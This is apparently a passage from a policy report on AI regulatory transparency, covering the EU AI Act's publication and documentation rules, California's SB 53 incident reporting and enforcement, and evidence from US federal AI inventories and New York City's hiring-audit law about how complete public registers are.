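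The amendment also helps watchers by requiring the AI Office to publish its decision, with the company's name, when it finds a breach or imposes a fine. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and show it to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. Most of the technical standards that a reader could use to judge a provider's claims are missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems has been published and that none has yet been requested for general-purpose models.

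SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, though some of its provisions start later (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law sets up no public register of releases or tests. Only the attorney general can enforce most of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than that on an average day. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices in carrying out its law to affect AI policy well beyond the state (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

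Older public records of algorithms give some idea of how complete such registers are. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' lists of AI uses and found 15 of them incomplete or inaccurate in places. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18. Employers decide whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the other 373 were breaking it and which had nothing to report.

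In both cases the gaps came to light because an institution with its own funding went through the records one by one.
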